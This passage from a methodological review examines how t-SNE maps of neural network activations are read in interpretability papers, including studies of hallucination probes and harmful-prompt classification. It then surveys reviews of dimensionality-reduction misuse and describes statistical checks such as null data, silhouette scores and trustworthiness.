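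Alternatively, the maps may have represented the activations correctly. Accuracy depends on the whole network, and VGG11 has several more layers after the last convolutional one. When accuracy was lowest, the mapped activations may have separated the digits well while the later layers still assigned many of them to the wrong class. A probe trained on the mapped layer would have tested this, but Draganov and Dohn report only the accuracy of the full network. Their experiment shows that a tidy map is poor evidence of an accurate network, but not that the map misrepresented the activations.

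### Two kinds of bag in an image network

*Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (Hoyt and Owen, 2021) compares t-SNE maps with the activations themselves. Hoyt and Owen studied ResNet50, a much deeper image network, which was trained first on a large collection of photographs and then to classify pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset with ten classes such as trousers, sandals and bags. They made a t-SNE map at each of 16 points in the network, from layer 17 to layer 173, using images that the network had not seen in training. For each map, they reduced the activations to 50 dimensions with PCA, then ran t-SNE with the same random seed.

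Up to layer 49, the bags formed two widely separated groups on the map. The pictures in one group showed purses with handles that stood well clear of the bag. Those in the other showed a mix of clutches, which have no strap, and satchels whose straps lay close to the bag. The groups had joined by about layer 91, and by layers 163 to 173 they seemed to have merged into one.

The two groups might have been an artefact of t-SNE, so Hoyt and Owen checked them with a linear projection. At each layer, they found the direction in activation space along which the bags varied most and plotted a histogram of the bags' positions along it. The histogram had two peaks by layer 27 at the latest, and the peaks soon became pronounced. A linear projection can't create a gap, so this is good evidence that the division existed in the activations.

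The split probably existed in the images as well. A purse with a raised handle has a different outline from a clutch, and early layers of an image network respond to features such as edges and shapes. But the first map comes from layer 17, so it doesn't show whether the pixels alone would have produced two groups. The pictures at the two ends of the histogram show what the direction measures. They looked very different, but the ends of a gradual range would also look different, so the main evidence for two groups is the histogram's two peaks.

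At the last layer, the map shows a single group of bags, but the histogram still has two peaks, which nearly touch. Hoyt and Owen suggest that networks can "diminish or even forget" structure within a class. For the bags, the histograms support the idea that the network diminished this structure, but not that it forgot it. Training put little pressure on the network to keep the two kinds apart, since it rewarded only the label "bag", and the finished network classified 983 of 1,000 test bags correctly.

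The histograms and maps also didn't match for sandals at intermediate layers. The histograms had two peaks, one for flat sandals and one for high-heeled sandals, but the maps didn't show two clear groups. This is close to a hidden cluster, although two peaks in a histogram don't prove a gap between the groups. A researcher who had looked only at the maps would have missed this split in the sandals, despite finding the two kinds of bag.

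Hoyt and Owen also studied a network that classifies colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes such as cats, dogs and trucks. They trained a linear classifier on the activations at each layer as a direct measure to compare with the maps. Its accuracy on test images rose up to layer 30 and improved little after that. In the maps, however, groups were only beginning to form at layer 30 and still overlapped a lot, while all ten classes were very well separated at layer 60, the final output.

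The classifier's results indicate that most of the information about the classes was already available in a simple form by layer 30. The later layers mainly rearranged it, pulling each class together and away from the others. A researcher comparing only the two maps might wrongly conclude that most of the information emerged after layer 30. The comparison of GPT-2 models in the first section relied on the same kind of visual difference. Better-separated groups in a larger model's map could likewise mean that the model arranges the same information more neatly.

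The map of the final layer also exaggerates how well the network tells cats from dogs. The two clusters were far apart, yet the network labelled 88 of 1,000 cats as dogs and 68 of 1,000 dogs as cats. Hoyt and Owen found some of the misclassified cats at one end of the dog cluster and noted that the network had classified them with confidence. The positions of the points at this layer reflect the network's predictions, so the gap shows that the network was seldom uncertain between the two classes, and only the colours show whether its predictions were correct.

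Hoyt and Owen could detect these disagreements because they measured the activations directly. Measurements taken from the map can't be used to check it. *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (2025) applies t-SNE to the final-layer activations of CLIP-ViT, an image model, for 73,000 pictures. It then runs k-means on the two-dimensional map and uses silhouette analysis to choose a number of clusters between 2 and 100. This produces 43 groups for its 1,000 test images.

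This silhouette analysis measures how distinct the groups are on the two-dimensional map. Bergam and colleagues proved that a well-clustered map can come from data in which the clusters are arbitrarily weak. The number 43 therefore describes the map and could change with the perplexity, so the procedure could not establish that CLIP-ViT distinguishes 43 kinds of picture. The exact number matters little here, because the researchers used the groups only to organise pictures for a study of how the brain responds to them.

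### Truthful and hallucinated answers

For language models, the most detailed comparison is in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, which includes t-SNE maps, PCA plots and probe scores for the same models. Its author, Aiersilan, tested three chat models with weights compressed to 4 bits. The models read questions together with ready-made answers, half of them truthful and half hallucinated, and Aiersilan recorded the hidden state at the last token of each answer. Each of the four datasets had up to 400 answers.

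On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the t-SNE maps of Llama-3.1-8B at block 14 and Qwen2.5-7B at block 19 showed truthful and hallucinated answers in distinct clusters. (A block is one of the network's repeated units.) PCA plots of the same blocks also showed clear separation. The probes separated the two kinds of answer too, with AUROCs of 0.914 for Llama and up to 0.925 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen truthful answer above a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

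Aiersilan concludes that Qwen's t-SNE map confirms a real geometric separation, "not an artifact of the linear classifier". The map is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence. The probe was scored on answers held out of training, so its scores already make it unlikely that it fit a chance pattern. The PCA plots, which are linear projections, are also better evidence than the t-SNE map.

However, the probe scores don't suggest a gap between truthful and hallucinated answers. If the probe's outputs for the two groups follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.914 puts the centres of the curves about 1.93 standard deviations apart, which predicts an accuracy of 83%. The linear probe's best accuracy for Llama was 82.5%, so the assumption fits well. Two equal normal curves combine into a single hump unless their centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart, so the answers probably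 form one continuous cloud along the probe's direction, with truthful answers more common at one end and hallucinated ones at the other.

A linear probe could miss a gap between truthful and hallucinated answers, but a small neural network trained as a nonlinear probe was no more accurate on Llama (81.3%). Both probes learned from only 280 answers, so more data might improve them. t-SNE may have shown two overlapping groups as separate, as it did with Liu and colleagues' two Gaussians. The probe results support the claim that truthfulness can be read from the activations, but not the stronger claim that truthful and hallucinated answers form separate clusters.

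The choice of layer also affects what the maps show. Aiersilan made further maps from the block with the highest separation ratio, the distance between the centres of the truthful and hallucinated answers divided by the average spread within the two classes. In six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, this was block 0, yet the two classes overlap heavily in the t-SNE and PCA maps of that block.

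Aiersilan attributes this to the identity of the tokens. The paper calls the embedding layer block 0. In this layer, a token's vector depends only on which token it is, not on the text before it, so all answers that end in the same token share a single point. If truthful and hallucinated answers end in certain tokens at different rates, the centres of the two classes will differ, although nothing in the vectors reflects whether an answer is true.

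The ratio can be high even when the classes overlap. Suppose 60% of truthful answers end in token A and 40% in token B, and the proportions are reversed for hallucinated answers. If the two tokens are one unit apart, the centres of the classes are 0.2 apart. The average distance of an answer from its own centre is 0.48, so the ratio is about 0.42. But the best possible guess from the last token is right only 60% of the time. The ratio can also be lower when the classes are easier to separate. For two round Gaussians in 100 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 1.93 apart, a typical point is about 10 units from its centre. The ratio is then only 0.19, although a linear probe could reach 83% accuracy, because the ratio counts spread in every direction, including those a probe can ignore.

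Here the maps were a better guide than the ratio computed in activation space, because they showed an overlap that the ratio concealed. But they showed the wrong layer for finding truthfulness. For Mistral-7B on HaluEval, a dataset of questions with supporting text, the groups overlap in the block-0 map, while a probe at block 18 had an AUROC of 0.998. A reader who saw only the block-0 map could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't encode the difference between the groups.

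The paper's synthetic dataset of true and false statements about capitals, chemical symbols, books and planets has a different problem. The maps of Mistral and Qwen showed clear groups on this dataset, and the probes were almost perfect. However, its 200 true statements are based on only 78 facts, so many facts must appear more than once. Identical statements give identical activations, which can produce tight clumps on a map. If copies appear in both the training and test data, they also make the probe's task easier. Both problems would be smaller, but still present, if the repeated facts were worded differently each time.

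Aiersilan used a perplexity of 30, reports a seed of 42 and ran the probes with three seeds. The list of settings doesn't mention the t-SNE initialisation. Each truthful answer in the datasets is paired with a hallucinated answer to the same question, so the topic of the question can't separate the colours, but differences in the answers' wording could.

### Harmful and safe prompts

Wording is a more serious problem in Hu, Datla and colleagues' *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026). They argue that chat models refuse harmful requests by recognising superficial patterns, without reasoning about why the requests are harmful. As part of their evidence, they compare two tasks for a probe. The alignment task is to distinguish harmful from safe prompts, and the reasoning task is to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to common-sense questions.

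Hu and colleagues trained a separate probe on the output of every attention head, one of the parallel units within a layer that pass information between tokens. On the alignment task, accuracy was close to 100% in all layers of Llama-2-7b-Chat and Mistral-7B. On the reasoning task, it stayed near 50% for the first 11 layers and rose to just over 60% in later ones. In the t-SNE maps, harmful and safe prompts were likewise well separated at every layer, whereas correct and incorrect answers were much harder to tell apart. Hu and colleagues write that the maps further confirm that the alignment task is easier, and suggest that the model may exploit shortcut features from early layers.

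The maps add little to the probes, although both indicate that the two sets of prompts differ in activation space. The maps show only the fifth head in each layer, which the researchers say they chose at random, and the appendix that presents them gives no perplexity, seed or initialisation. The researchers probed every head and tested the probes on the 30% of examples held out from training, so the probe results are much stronger evidence of the difference.

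They also share a confound. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and other collections of harmful requests, while the safe ones came from Natural Questions, a set of search engine queries. AdvBench consists largely of commands, such as requests to write something, so the two classes differ in grammar and style as well as in harmfulness. A model could separate commands from search queries without representing harmfulness. The near-perfect accuracy in the earliest layers fits this explanation, since those layers contain a lot of information about individual words. It doesn't rule out early recognition of harmful vocabulary, however.

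The reasoning task was much better controlled. Each question appeared with a correct or an incorrect answer after the same introductory phrase, so the two classes had nearly the same wording. The contrast between the tasks may therefore come from how the researchers built the datasets. A fair comparison would need safe prompts that resemble the harmful ones in form and vocabulary.

Hu and colleagues switched off the early attention heads with the best scores on the reasoning task. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 41% to 24%, but its safety rate fell only from 100% to 99.6%. The result supports their claim that refusals don't depend on those heads. The experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the separation visible on the maps, because they chose the heads for their role in reasoning.

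### Categories of harmful text

The colours in the *HarmProfile* map, described in the first section, stand for categories such as fraud or harassment. The map therefore compares kinds of harm with one another and doesn't show whether harmful text differs from safe text.

Even perfectly separated clusters would show only that texts in different categories differ in some way that the vectors capture. They would reveal nothing about how the 23 language models that wrote the texts represent harm internally, because the vectors are not activations of those models.

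The categories differed in task framing as well as vocabulary. All the texts in a category could therefore share phrases or formats, and a map coloured by category can't show whether they cluster because of these or because of shared meaning.

The researchers also measured distances between text vectors directly. For each model and category, they averaged the distances from every text to its 16 nearest neighbours to measure how varied the texts in that category were. This average doesn't test the claim about clusters, which depends on how distances within a category compare with distances between categories. The scores for variety in wording, sentence meaning and topic were moderately correlated with one another (0.47 to 0.51). These correlations concern differences between models, not clusters, but they suggest that wording and meaning are hard to separate in these texts.

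### Clusters that follow another property

Maps in two other 2026 papers show how a confound can produce groups. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) compares harmful spoken requests with harmless spoken questions, using three encoders (networks that turn an input into a list of numbers). WavLM, which captures the acoustic properties of speech, gave the clearest separation on a t-SNE map. The map separated synthetic voices from human ones because, as the researchers explain, the harmful clips contained artefacts of synthetic speech, while the harmless questions were natural recordings.

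Harmful and harmless clips separated moderately with Sentence-BERT, which processed written transcripts, but overlapped heavily with Whisper, a speech-recognition model. The researchers infer that the two kinds of audio overlap in Whisper's representation space. A map alone can't establish this, because t-SNE can hide real groups, as it did when Bergam and colleagues added points to the news articles. Whisper's activations must contain enough information about the words to produce a transcript, and the transcripts did separate to some extent. A probe might therefore distinguish the two kinds of clip in Whisper's activations even though they overlap on the map.

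*Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) compares three ways of training a model to detect hate speech. The researchers coloured each map twice, once by whether a text was hateful and once by the group of people it targeted, which they treated as a rough stand-in for the topic.

For two of the methods, IMPCON and SHAREDCON, the second colouring showed that texts from the dataset used in training clustered by target group. In the IMPCON map, these clusters often mixed hateful and harmless texts. The maps for SHAREDCON and the researchers' own method, IMPSH, separated hateful from harmless texts more clearly. The researchers describe these observations as qualitative and warn that they can vary with the t-SNE settings.

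The second colouring was informative because the dataset contained both hateful and harmless texts about the same groups. If the hateful texts had all targeted one group and the harmless texts had all been about another, the two colourings would have been identical. In Hu and colleagues' data, every harmful prompt came from one kind of source and every safe prompt from another, so recolouring their map by source would only reproduce the original picture.

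## How researchers use and misread these maps

The examples in the previous section don't show how common such readings are, because they aren't a random sample. Reviews of neighbouring fields give a better idea of why researchers choose t-SNE, what they use its maps for and which of those uses the method supports.

### A review of 136 papers

The most detailed review comes from visual analytics, the field that builds interactive tools for exploring data by eye. For *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) searched the field's main journals and conferences for papers that used dimensionality reduction (methods such as t-SNE and PCA). They retrieved 312 papers published since 2008 and kept 136. Two coders recorded each paper's methods, what they were used for and the stated reason for choosing them. Their initial agreement was moderate (a Cohen's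 kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and they resolved their disagreements in three rounds of discussion.

t-SNE appeared in 75 of the 136 papers and UMAP in 31. PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS) appeared in more than 20 each.

Jeon and colleagues count the use of a method as misuse if the method doesn't preserve the kind of structure that the task depends on, which they judged from earlier benchmarks, user studies and case studies. They classify reading distances off a t-SNE map as misuse and looking for clusters on one as correct use, whether or not the paper's conclusions are true, so their misuse rate doesn't measure how many papers reached false conclusions. The coders also ignored settings such as perplexity, because almost none of the papers reported them.

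### Seven tasks

The review sorts the uses of a map into seven tasks:

| Task | What the reader wants to know | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood identification | Which points are similar to this one? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Outlier identification | Which points don't belong to a cluster? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Cluster identification | What groups are there? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Point distance | How different are these points? | PCA, MDS |
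| Class separability | How distinct are groups with different labels? | PCA, MDS |
| Cluster distance | Which clusters resemble each other? | PCA, MDS |
| Cluster density | How varied are the points within a cluster? | PCA, MDS |

t-SNE and UMAP suit the three identification tasks, according to Jeon and colleagues, because they treat similarity almost as a yes-or-no matter: two points are neighbours or they aren't. The other four tasks require degrees of difference, which PCA and MDS preserve better.

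The review charts misuse by task but doesn't give exact figures. Most papers on the identification tasks used suitable methods, but far fewer did for the other four tasks. This pattern could arise even if researchers ignored the task when choosing a method. If everyone chose t-SNE or UMAP three times out of four regardless of the task, three quarters of the choices would be suitable for identification and only one quarter for the other tasks. About half of the papers that used PCA or MDS also misused them, which suggests that many researchers choose a method without considering the task.

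Wattenberg and colleagues published a guide to t-SNE in 2016, and a similar guide to UMAP appeared in 2019. Jeon and colleagues found the same pattern when they included only papers from 2016 onward, or only those from 2019 onward. The guides may have helped some readers, but the problem persisted.

### Why separating labelled classes is an unsuitable task

Interpretability researchers who colour a map by an attribute are usually judging class separability. Jeon and colleagues note that people often do this to show how a supervised model distinguishes between classes. They define separability by how much the classes mix and how far apart they are. They accept that t-SNE can show mixing well, since mixing depends on which points are neighbours, but they call it unsuitable for judging separability because it exaggerates the distance between classes and its settings can change that distance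 a lot.

A t-SNE map gives some support to a claim about mixing, such as "harmful prompts mostly have other harmful prompts as neighbours", but very little to a claim about distance, such as "the model places harmful prompts far from harmless ones". The phrase "well separated" could mean either. Chari and Pachter's test on mouse embryo cells showed that even mixing can't always be read reliably from a map.

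If the same researcher removed the colours and looked for groups, the task would become cluster identification, which the review would count as a correct use of t-SNE. That standard is lenient, because t-SNE can produce clumps from random noise. Calling a task suitable means only that t-SNE does comparatively well at it, so the result still needs checking.

### The reasons researchers give

Jeon and colleagues found no stated reason for the choice of method in 44% of the papers. In other papers, researchers defended t-SNE or UMAP as faithful to the data, popular, stable, fast or easy to interpret. Some claimed faithfulness even when they used the method for an unsuitable task. One paper cited t-SNE's non-convex optimisation as a reason to call it stable, but non-convexity is why different starting points can lead to different maps.

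"Easy to interpret" here meant that the method produced visually distinct clusters. That may be a sensible criterion for a tool that lets users select groups of points, but it favours methods that exaggerate clusters, so it is a poor one when the clusters are supposed to be evidence.

Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use these methods. Six were visual-analytics researchers and six came from other fields, including computer vision and language processing. Five had used t-SNE or UMAP because fellow researchers recommended it, and two had asked ChatGPT which method to use. Three chose UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise an alternative. Four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA.

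The answers most worrying for interpretability were about the settings. Eight of the 12 people had adjusted them by hand to get a map that was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four had done so without understanding what the settings did. A reader who sees only the published map can't tell how many others the researcher discarded. Twelve people are too few to estimate how common this practice is, but it clearly exists.

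Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight specialists in dimensionality reduction who had written papers addressing the misuse. All eight agreed that misuse persists. Their agreement adds little, since the interviewers first described the misuse they had found and then asked why it persisted. The specialists' explanations are more informative. Five blamed the polished software libraries for t-SNE and UMAP, because alternatives are harder to find and run. Two suspected that people prefer pictures with well-separated clusters.

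As a long-term remedy, Jeon and colleagues propose software that helps with the settings and warns about unsuitable ones but leaves the final choice to the user. They worry that full automation would leave users with no reason to learn how the methods work. They also recommend workshops and tutorials, since published guides have not been enough. For immediate use, they suggest four steps:

1. Decide what the task is.
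2. Choose a method and a quality measure that fit it.
3. Tune the settings using that measure.
4. Mark the points that the map distorts.

They didn't test whether any of these remedies reduces misuse. Choosing the measure in advance would at least make it harder to pick a map by its appearance, if the measure compares the map with the original data. If it only scored how well the colours separate on the map, tuning would automatically pick the map with the clearest separation, even if the original data didn't support it.

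Jeon and colleagues suggest that misuse may be even more common outside visual analytics, where people know less about these methods. That is plausible for interpretability, but the review can't establish it. Misuse may also have different consequences in the two fields. Users of visual-analytics tools often select data from a map for closer study, which gives them a chance to notice errors that readers of a printed map in an interpretability paper don't have.

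### Maps in four scientific fields

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) studied published plots in biology, chemistry, physics and business. Jeon also co-wrote this review, so agreement between the two is not fully independent.

Their search returned 52,141 papers from the previous five years, of which 21,083 had more than five citations. They drew 500 papers from each field, kept those with an easily available PDF and a plot of the reduced data, and then chose papers at random for close reading. After they removed a few that belonged to other fields, 71 remained: 20 in biology, 20 in chemistry, 17 in business and 14 in physics. They recorded what the authors of each paper interpreted in their plots, and one paper could count in several rows:

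| What the authors interpreted | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Several clusters | 46 | 65% |
| Global patterns, such as the meaning of axes or regions | 34 | 48% |
| The relationship to another variable, often shown by colour | 29 | 41% |
| A single cluster | 23 | 32% |
| A single point | 9 | 13% |
| Several individual points | 8 | 11% |
| Outliers | 5 | 7% |

These categories don't match the seven tasks above, but comparing several clusters often involves the distances between them, which t-SNE maps can distort. Cashman and colleagues found that authors commonly interpret such distances on maps that don't preserve them. Some authors also labelled the axes of t-SNE or UMAP maps as if the directions had a meaning, or ran statistical tests on the reduced data. The review describes these mistakes but doesn't count them.

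Of the three workflows Cashman and colleagues identified, the most common was using a plot to confirm a claim rather than to explore the data. In one physics paper, researchers measured honey with an "electronic tongue", a set of electrical sensors, and plotted the measurements with PCA. They took the separation between honeys from different flowers as confirmation that the device could tell them apart. Cashman and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on all the measurements may be more appropriate, since a plot discards information. The usual interpretability argument has the same form as the honey example. Researchers plot a model's activations and take the separation between true and false statements as confirmation that the model can tell them apart.

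The percentages don't transfer to interpretability. PCA was by far the most common method in the sample, which excludes computer science. Many of the datasets also had far fewer dimensions than activations do. Among papers that reported the number of dimensions, the average was 12 in physics and 19 in business, compared with 751 in chemistry and 2,186 in biology. A language model's activations, with thousands of dimensions, are closest to the biology data, where t-SNE and UMAP were more common.

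### Forty-five papers on learned representations

Draganov and Dohn come closest to interpretability. The 45 articles they examine, dating from 2015 to 2023, all use t-SNE or UMAP to map what a neural network has learned. They describe the shared purpose as verifying that the network extracts the right features. Many of the articles concern images, video or the adaptation of a network to new kinds of data. Others deal with music, deepfakes or medical images, and only a few concern text alone.

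The list shows that this way of reading maps is well established across machine learning, but not how common it is, because Draganov and Dohn don't describe how they found the articles or how many others they looked at. They also don't record what each article concluded from its map or what other evidence it had, so an article that includes a map as an illustration beside a strong accuracy result counts the same as one that relies on the map. Measuring misuse in interpretability would require randomly sampling interpretability papers and recording the exact claim that each one bases on its map.

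### Can t-SNE show outliers?

In their review, Jeon and colleagues class outlier identification as suitable for t-SNE, but Bergam and colleagues proved that no t-SNE map can show an extreme outlier as extreme. They disagree partly because they define the task differently. In the review, identifying an outlier means deciding whether a point belongs to a cluster, often to find examples with doubtful labels. The point only has to stand visibly apart or lie among points of another colour. The theorem limits how far apart a point can stand, but a point well within that limit could still be easy to spot, so the theorem alone doesn't contradict the review.

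In the experiments, t-SNE mixed fraudulent transactions in with legitimate ones, so it failed to tell outliers from members, which is the task in the review. This result is hard to reconcile with the reasoning of Jeon and colleagues that t-SNE should set outliers apart because it separates neighbours from non-neighbours. t-SNE gives even a remote point neighbours, which pull it in.

The review also cites a user study in support, by Xia and colleagues, in which t-SNE and UMAP were the most effective methods for identifying outliers. The results may conflict because they involve different kinds of outlier. A prompt with the wrong label is easy to see on a coloured map if it sits among prompts of the other class. But t-SNE may also place a prompt among many others when its activations are unlike any of theirs. A t-SNE map can therefore help to find labelling errors, but it is unreliable for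 finding prompts with unusual activations.

### Is PCA safer for finding clusters?

Cashman and colleagues consider PCA inappropriate for identifying clusters, and Jeon and colleagues prefer t-SNE and UMAP for this task. Both cite Xia and colleagues, whose participants identified clusters best on t-SNE and UMAP maps. Draganov and Dohn stress that PCA has the advantage of supporting precise statements about the variance of the original data, whereas it is unclear what guarantees UMAP maps come with. But Cashman and colleagues also advise designers of visual-analytics tools to consider linear methods more often, because users know them and can interpret them more easily.

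Much of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish finding possible clusters from confirming them. PCA can miss real groups. In one of the chemistry papers, it could not clearly separate three species of turmeric and its relatives, but a method that used the species labels could. With only 42 samples, though, that method might have found a separation by chance. PCA has an advantage for confirming clusters because it cannot create a gap that isn't in the data.

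Cashman and colleagues nevertheless warn that clusters found with PCA may not be clusters in the original space. This can depend on how a cluster is defined. Suppose two groups in 100 dimensions have centres 3 units apart along one axis, with a standard deviation of 0.25 along that axis and 1 along each of the other 99. With enough points, PCA shows two groups with a wide gap. In the full space, however, two points of the same group are typically about 14.1 apart and two points of different groups about 14.4, so the silhouette score is only about 0.02. The two groups are clusters if the definition requires an empty region between them, but barely so if it compares average distances.

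t-SNE can fail to find clusters, as it did on the five datasets in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*. PCA's advantage over t-SNE in showing distances depends on the data. For the Wikipedia paragraphs that de Bodt and colleagues mapped, PCA preserved distances only slightly better than t-SNE, so neither map would reliably show how far apart two groups of texts are.

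## Checking whether a cluster exists in the activations

A group on a t-SNE map suggests that its points also form a cluster in the activations. It is worth first rerunning t-SNE with different settings to see whether the group still appears, since this takes only computing time. To test the hypothesis, a researcher then needs to list the points in the group and compare that list with the activations themselves.

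### A grid of maps

For 2,000 activations, a reasonable grid might use perplexities of 5, 30, 100 and 500, each with one PCA start and five random starts, for a total of 24 maps. One PCA start is enough because the seed matters only for random starts. Fixing the grid in advance and publishing every map prevents the researcher from picking the most attractive one.

People can easily see what they hope to see in 24 pictures, so it helps to count something. In *XCVATR*, a paper on gene variants in single cells, researchers ran t-SNE 100 times on 1,170 cells with different seeds and counted how many different cells appeared in each cell's neighbourhood over all the runs. The count would be 10 if a cell kept the same ten neighbours every time, and about 670 if its neighbours were random.

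A grid of maps shows which features depend on the settings, such as the clumps in random noise at perplexity 2 or the breaks in the trefoil knot. But agreement among the maps doesn't prove that a group exists. All runs at one perplexity use the same affinities, and Bergam and colleagues built impostor datasets whose affinities match those of the originals at every perplexity. The whole grid would therefore look the same whether the gaps in activation space were wide or almost absent. t-SNE may also separate two overlapping groups on every map.

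A group that appears at only some perplexities can still be real. A real group of 40 prompts can disappear from the map at perplexity 500, because t-SNE then has to count prompts outside the group as neighbours of those inside it.

### Scores in the original space

The next step is to leave the map and measure the listed groups in activation space. Three measurements are easy to make:

- The silhouette score measures how separate the groups are. Here it should use distances between activations, not distances on the map.
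- A distance matrix shows the distance between every pair of points as a shade in a grid. With the points sorted by group, compact groups appear as blocks along the diagonal.
- The same-label share is the average fraction of a point's nearest neighbours, say ten, that carry its label. The label can be a group from the map or a value of the attribute.

These measurements can disagree. The two groups in 100 dimensions from the previous section, which have a wide gap along one axis and a lot of variation along the other 99, have a silhouette score of only about 0.02. But by a rough calculation, with 1,000 points in each group, nearly 80% of a point's ten nearest neighbours belong to its own group, compared with 50% by chance. The silhouette score is low because it averages over all distances, and the 99 uninformative axes dominate that average. The nearest neighbours come from the extreme low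 end of the distances, where being slightly closer on average to its own group greatly increases the share of a point's neighbours that come from that group. A researcher who computed only the silhouette score might dismiss two real groups.

The opposite error is just as easy to make, because none of the three measurements requires a gap between the groups. If we cut a one-dimensional Gaussian in half at its mean, the two halves have a silhouette score of about 0.55, nearly all points have neighbours only from their own half, and the sorted distance matrix shows two blocks. But the data form one continuous cloud that is densest at the cut.

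To check for a gap directly, a researcher can project the points onto the line through the centres of the two groups and look for an empty stretch between two peaks in a histogram. In thousands of dimensions, the histogram can show a false gap if the same points are used to determine the line and fill the histogram. Suppose we draw 1,000 points of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and split them at random into two groups of 500. The centres of the groups will be about 4 units apart by chance. Each point has pulled its own group's centre slightly towards itself, so the histogram shows two peaks about four standard deviations apart. The two peaks disappear if half the points determine the line and the other half fill the histogram.

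Holding points back for testing works for an attribute whose values the researcher knew in advance, but only partly for groups found on a map, because t-SNE used all the points, including those held back, to form the groups.

### Null data

Null data are artificial data with no clusters that otherwise resemble the activations. Running the whole procedure on them shows what scores it produces when there is nothing to find:

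1. Compute the mean and covariance of the activations.
2. Draw the same number of points from a single Gaussian with that mean and covariance.
3. Make the maps with the same preprocessing and settings, and pick out groups by the same rule.
4. Compute the same scores for these groups in the original space of the null data.
5. Repeat this with, say, 99 null datasets and compare their scores with the real one.

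If the activations came from the same Gaussian, the real score would beat all 99 others only about 1 time in 100. The rule for picking out groups has to be explicit, such as a clustering algorithm with fixed settings, because a researcher can't consistently circle groups by eye on 99 maps.

The points in a clump on a map of random noise really are slightly closer to one another than to other points, so groups chosen from a map score better than random groups even when no clusters exist. This procedure accounts for that bias because the null groups have the same advantage.

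Matching the covariance matters because a gap between two groups adds variance along one direction. The matching Gaussian is stretched along that direction too, so a clustering algorithm that splits it in half can get a fairly high silhouette score. The real groups have to score higher than this, whereas the score from a round Gaussian would be too easy to exceed. If there are fewer points than dimensions, the covariance estimate is poor, and distances vary more in the null data than in the activations. Reducing the activations to a few dozen PCA directions first makes the comparison fairer, but limits it to those directions.

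*Manifold learning for fMRI time-varying functional connectivity*, a study of brain scans, made null data by shuffling each column of the data separately. This keeps the values in each column but destroys the correlations between columns, so a single stretched cloud could pass a test against this null without containing any clusters. The study also used a second null that preserved the similarity between successive moments in the signals. Maps of token activations may need a similar null, because tokens from the same text share much of their context and can form a clump for that reason alone. Null data that treat every token as independent would contain no such clumps.

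Shuffling the labels at random leaves every point in place, so this test can show that the attribute is related to position, but not that the points form groups. For the Gaussian cut in half, the silhouette score is 0.55 with the original labels and near 0 with shuffled ones. That difference would be highly significant, even though the points form only one cloud.

A better score on the activations than on the null data shows that the activations don't come from a single Gaussian. Clusters could explain the difference, but so could a curved shape or a few extreme coordinates. If the score is no better, t-SNE may still have hidden a real group. The comparison also can't detect a confound, because prompts written from two templates may form real clusters that have nothing to do with the attribute.

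### Trustworthiness, continuity, precision and recall

We can separately check whether the map kept the neighbourhoods of activation space. Trustworthiness and continuity are two widely used scores for this. For each point, we list its $k$ nearest neighbours in activation space and its $k$ nearest on the map. A false neighbour appears only in the map list, and a missed neighbour appears only in the activation-space list.

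Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours according to how far away they really are:

$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\,\in\,F_i}\left(r_{ij}-k\right)$$

Here $F_i$ is the set of false neighbours of point $i$, and $r_{ij}$ is the rank of $j$ when we sort all other points by their distance from $i$ in activation space. The fraction in front scales the score to between 0 and 1 if $k$ is less than half of $n$. Continuity uses the same formula, but with missed neighbours instead of false ones and ranks on the map instead of in activation space.

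Suppose a dataset has six points, A to F. From nearest to farthest, A's neighbours are B, C, D, E and F in activation space, and B, E, C, D and F on the map. With $k = 2$, E is a false neighbour because it is among A's two nearest points only on the map. Its rank in activation space is 4, so its penalty is $4 - 2 = 2$. C is a missed neighbour with rank 3 on the map, so its penalty is $3 - 2 = 1$. The worst possible penalty for a single point is 5, so A has a trustworthiness of $1 - 2/5 = 0.6$ and a continuity of $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$. The scores for the dataset are the averages over all six points.

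Neighbourhood precision is the share of a point's map neighbours that are true neighbours, and neighbourhood recall is the share of its true neighbours that are also its map neighbours. For A, both are 1/2. They differ when the lists of true neighbours and map neighbours have different lengths. If we count B, C and D as true neighbours but still count only two map neighbours, precision stays at 1/2 and recall falls to 1/3.

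Low trustworthiness means that a group on the map may contain points that don't belong together, and low continuity means that the map may have split a group. High scores don't confirm a cluster. The clumps in random noise at perplexity 2 consist of points that are one another's nearest neighbours, so they can score well for small $k$. An impostor dataset keeps the rank order of all distances, so for the same map its scores are identical to those of the original. None of the four measures can therefore be used to judge the width of a gap.

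Some low scores are also unavoidable, because a point can resemble several groups that don't resemble each other, and a map has to put it in one place. *When One Point Is Not Enough* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026) gives an example from a network that reads house numbers. The network took an image of a 1 for a 7, and the map showed the image only among the sevens, although its activations were also similar to those of the ones. Trustworthiness and continuity may drop for such a point, but they can also drop because the optimisation failed, and the scores don't show which happened.

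*Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 papers on the reliability of such maps, recommends measures designed for clusters when the task is to find clusters. One pair it mentions is Steadiness and Cohesiveness. Scores based on single neighbourhoods are better suited to claims about which points are near each other.

### Precision and recall before the map exists

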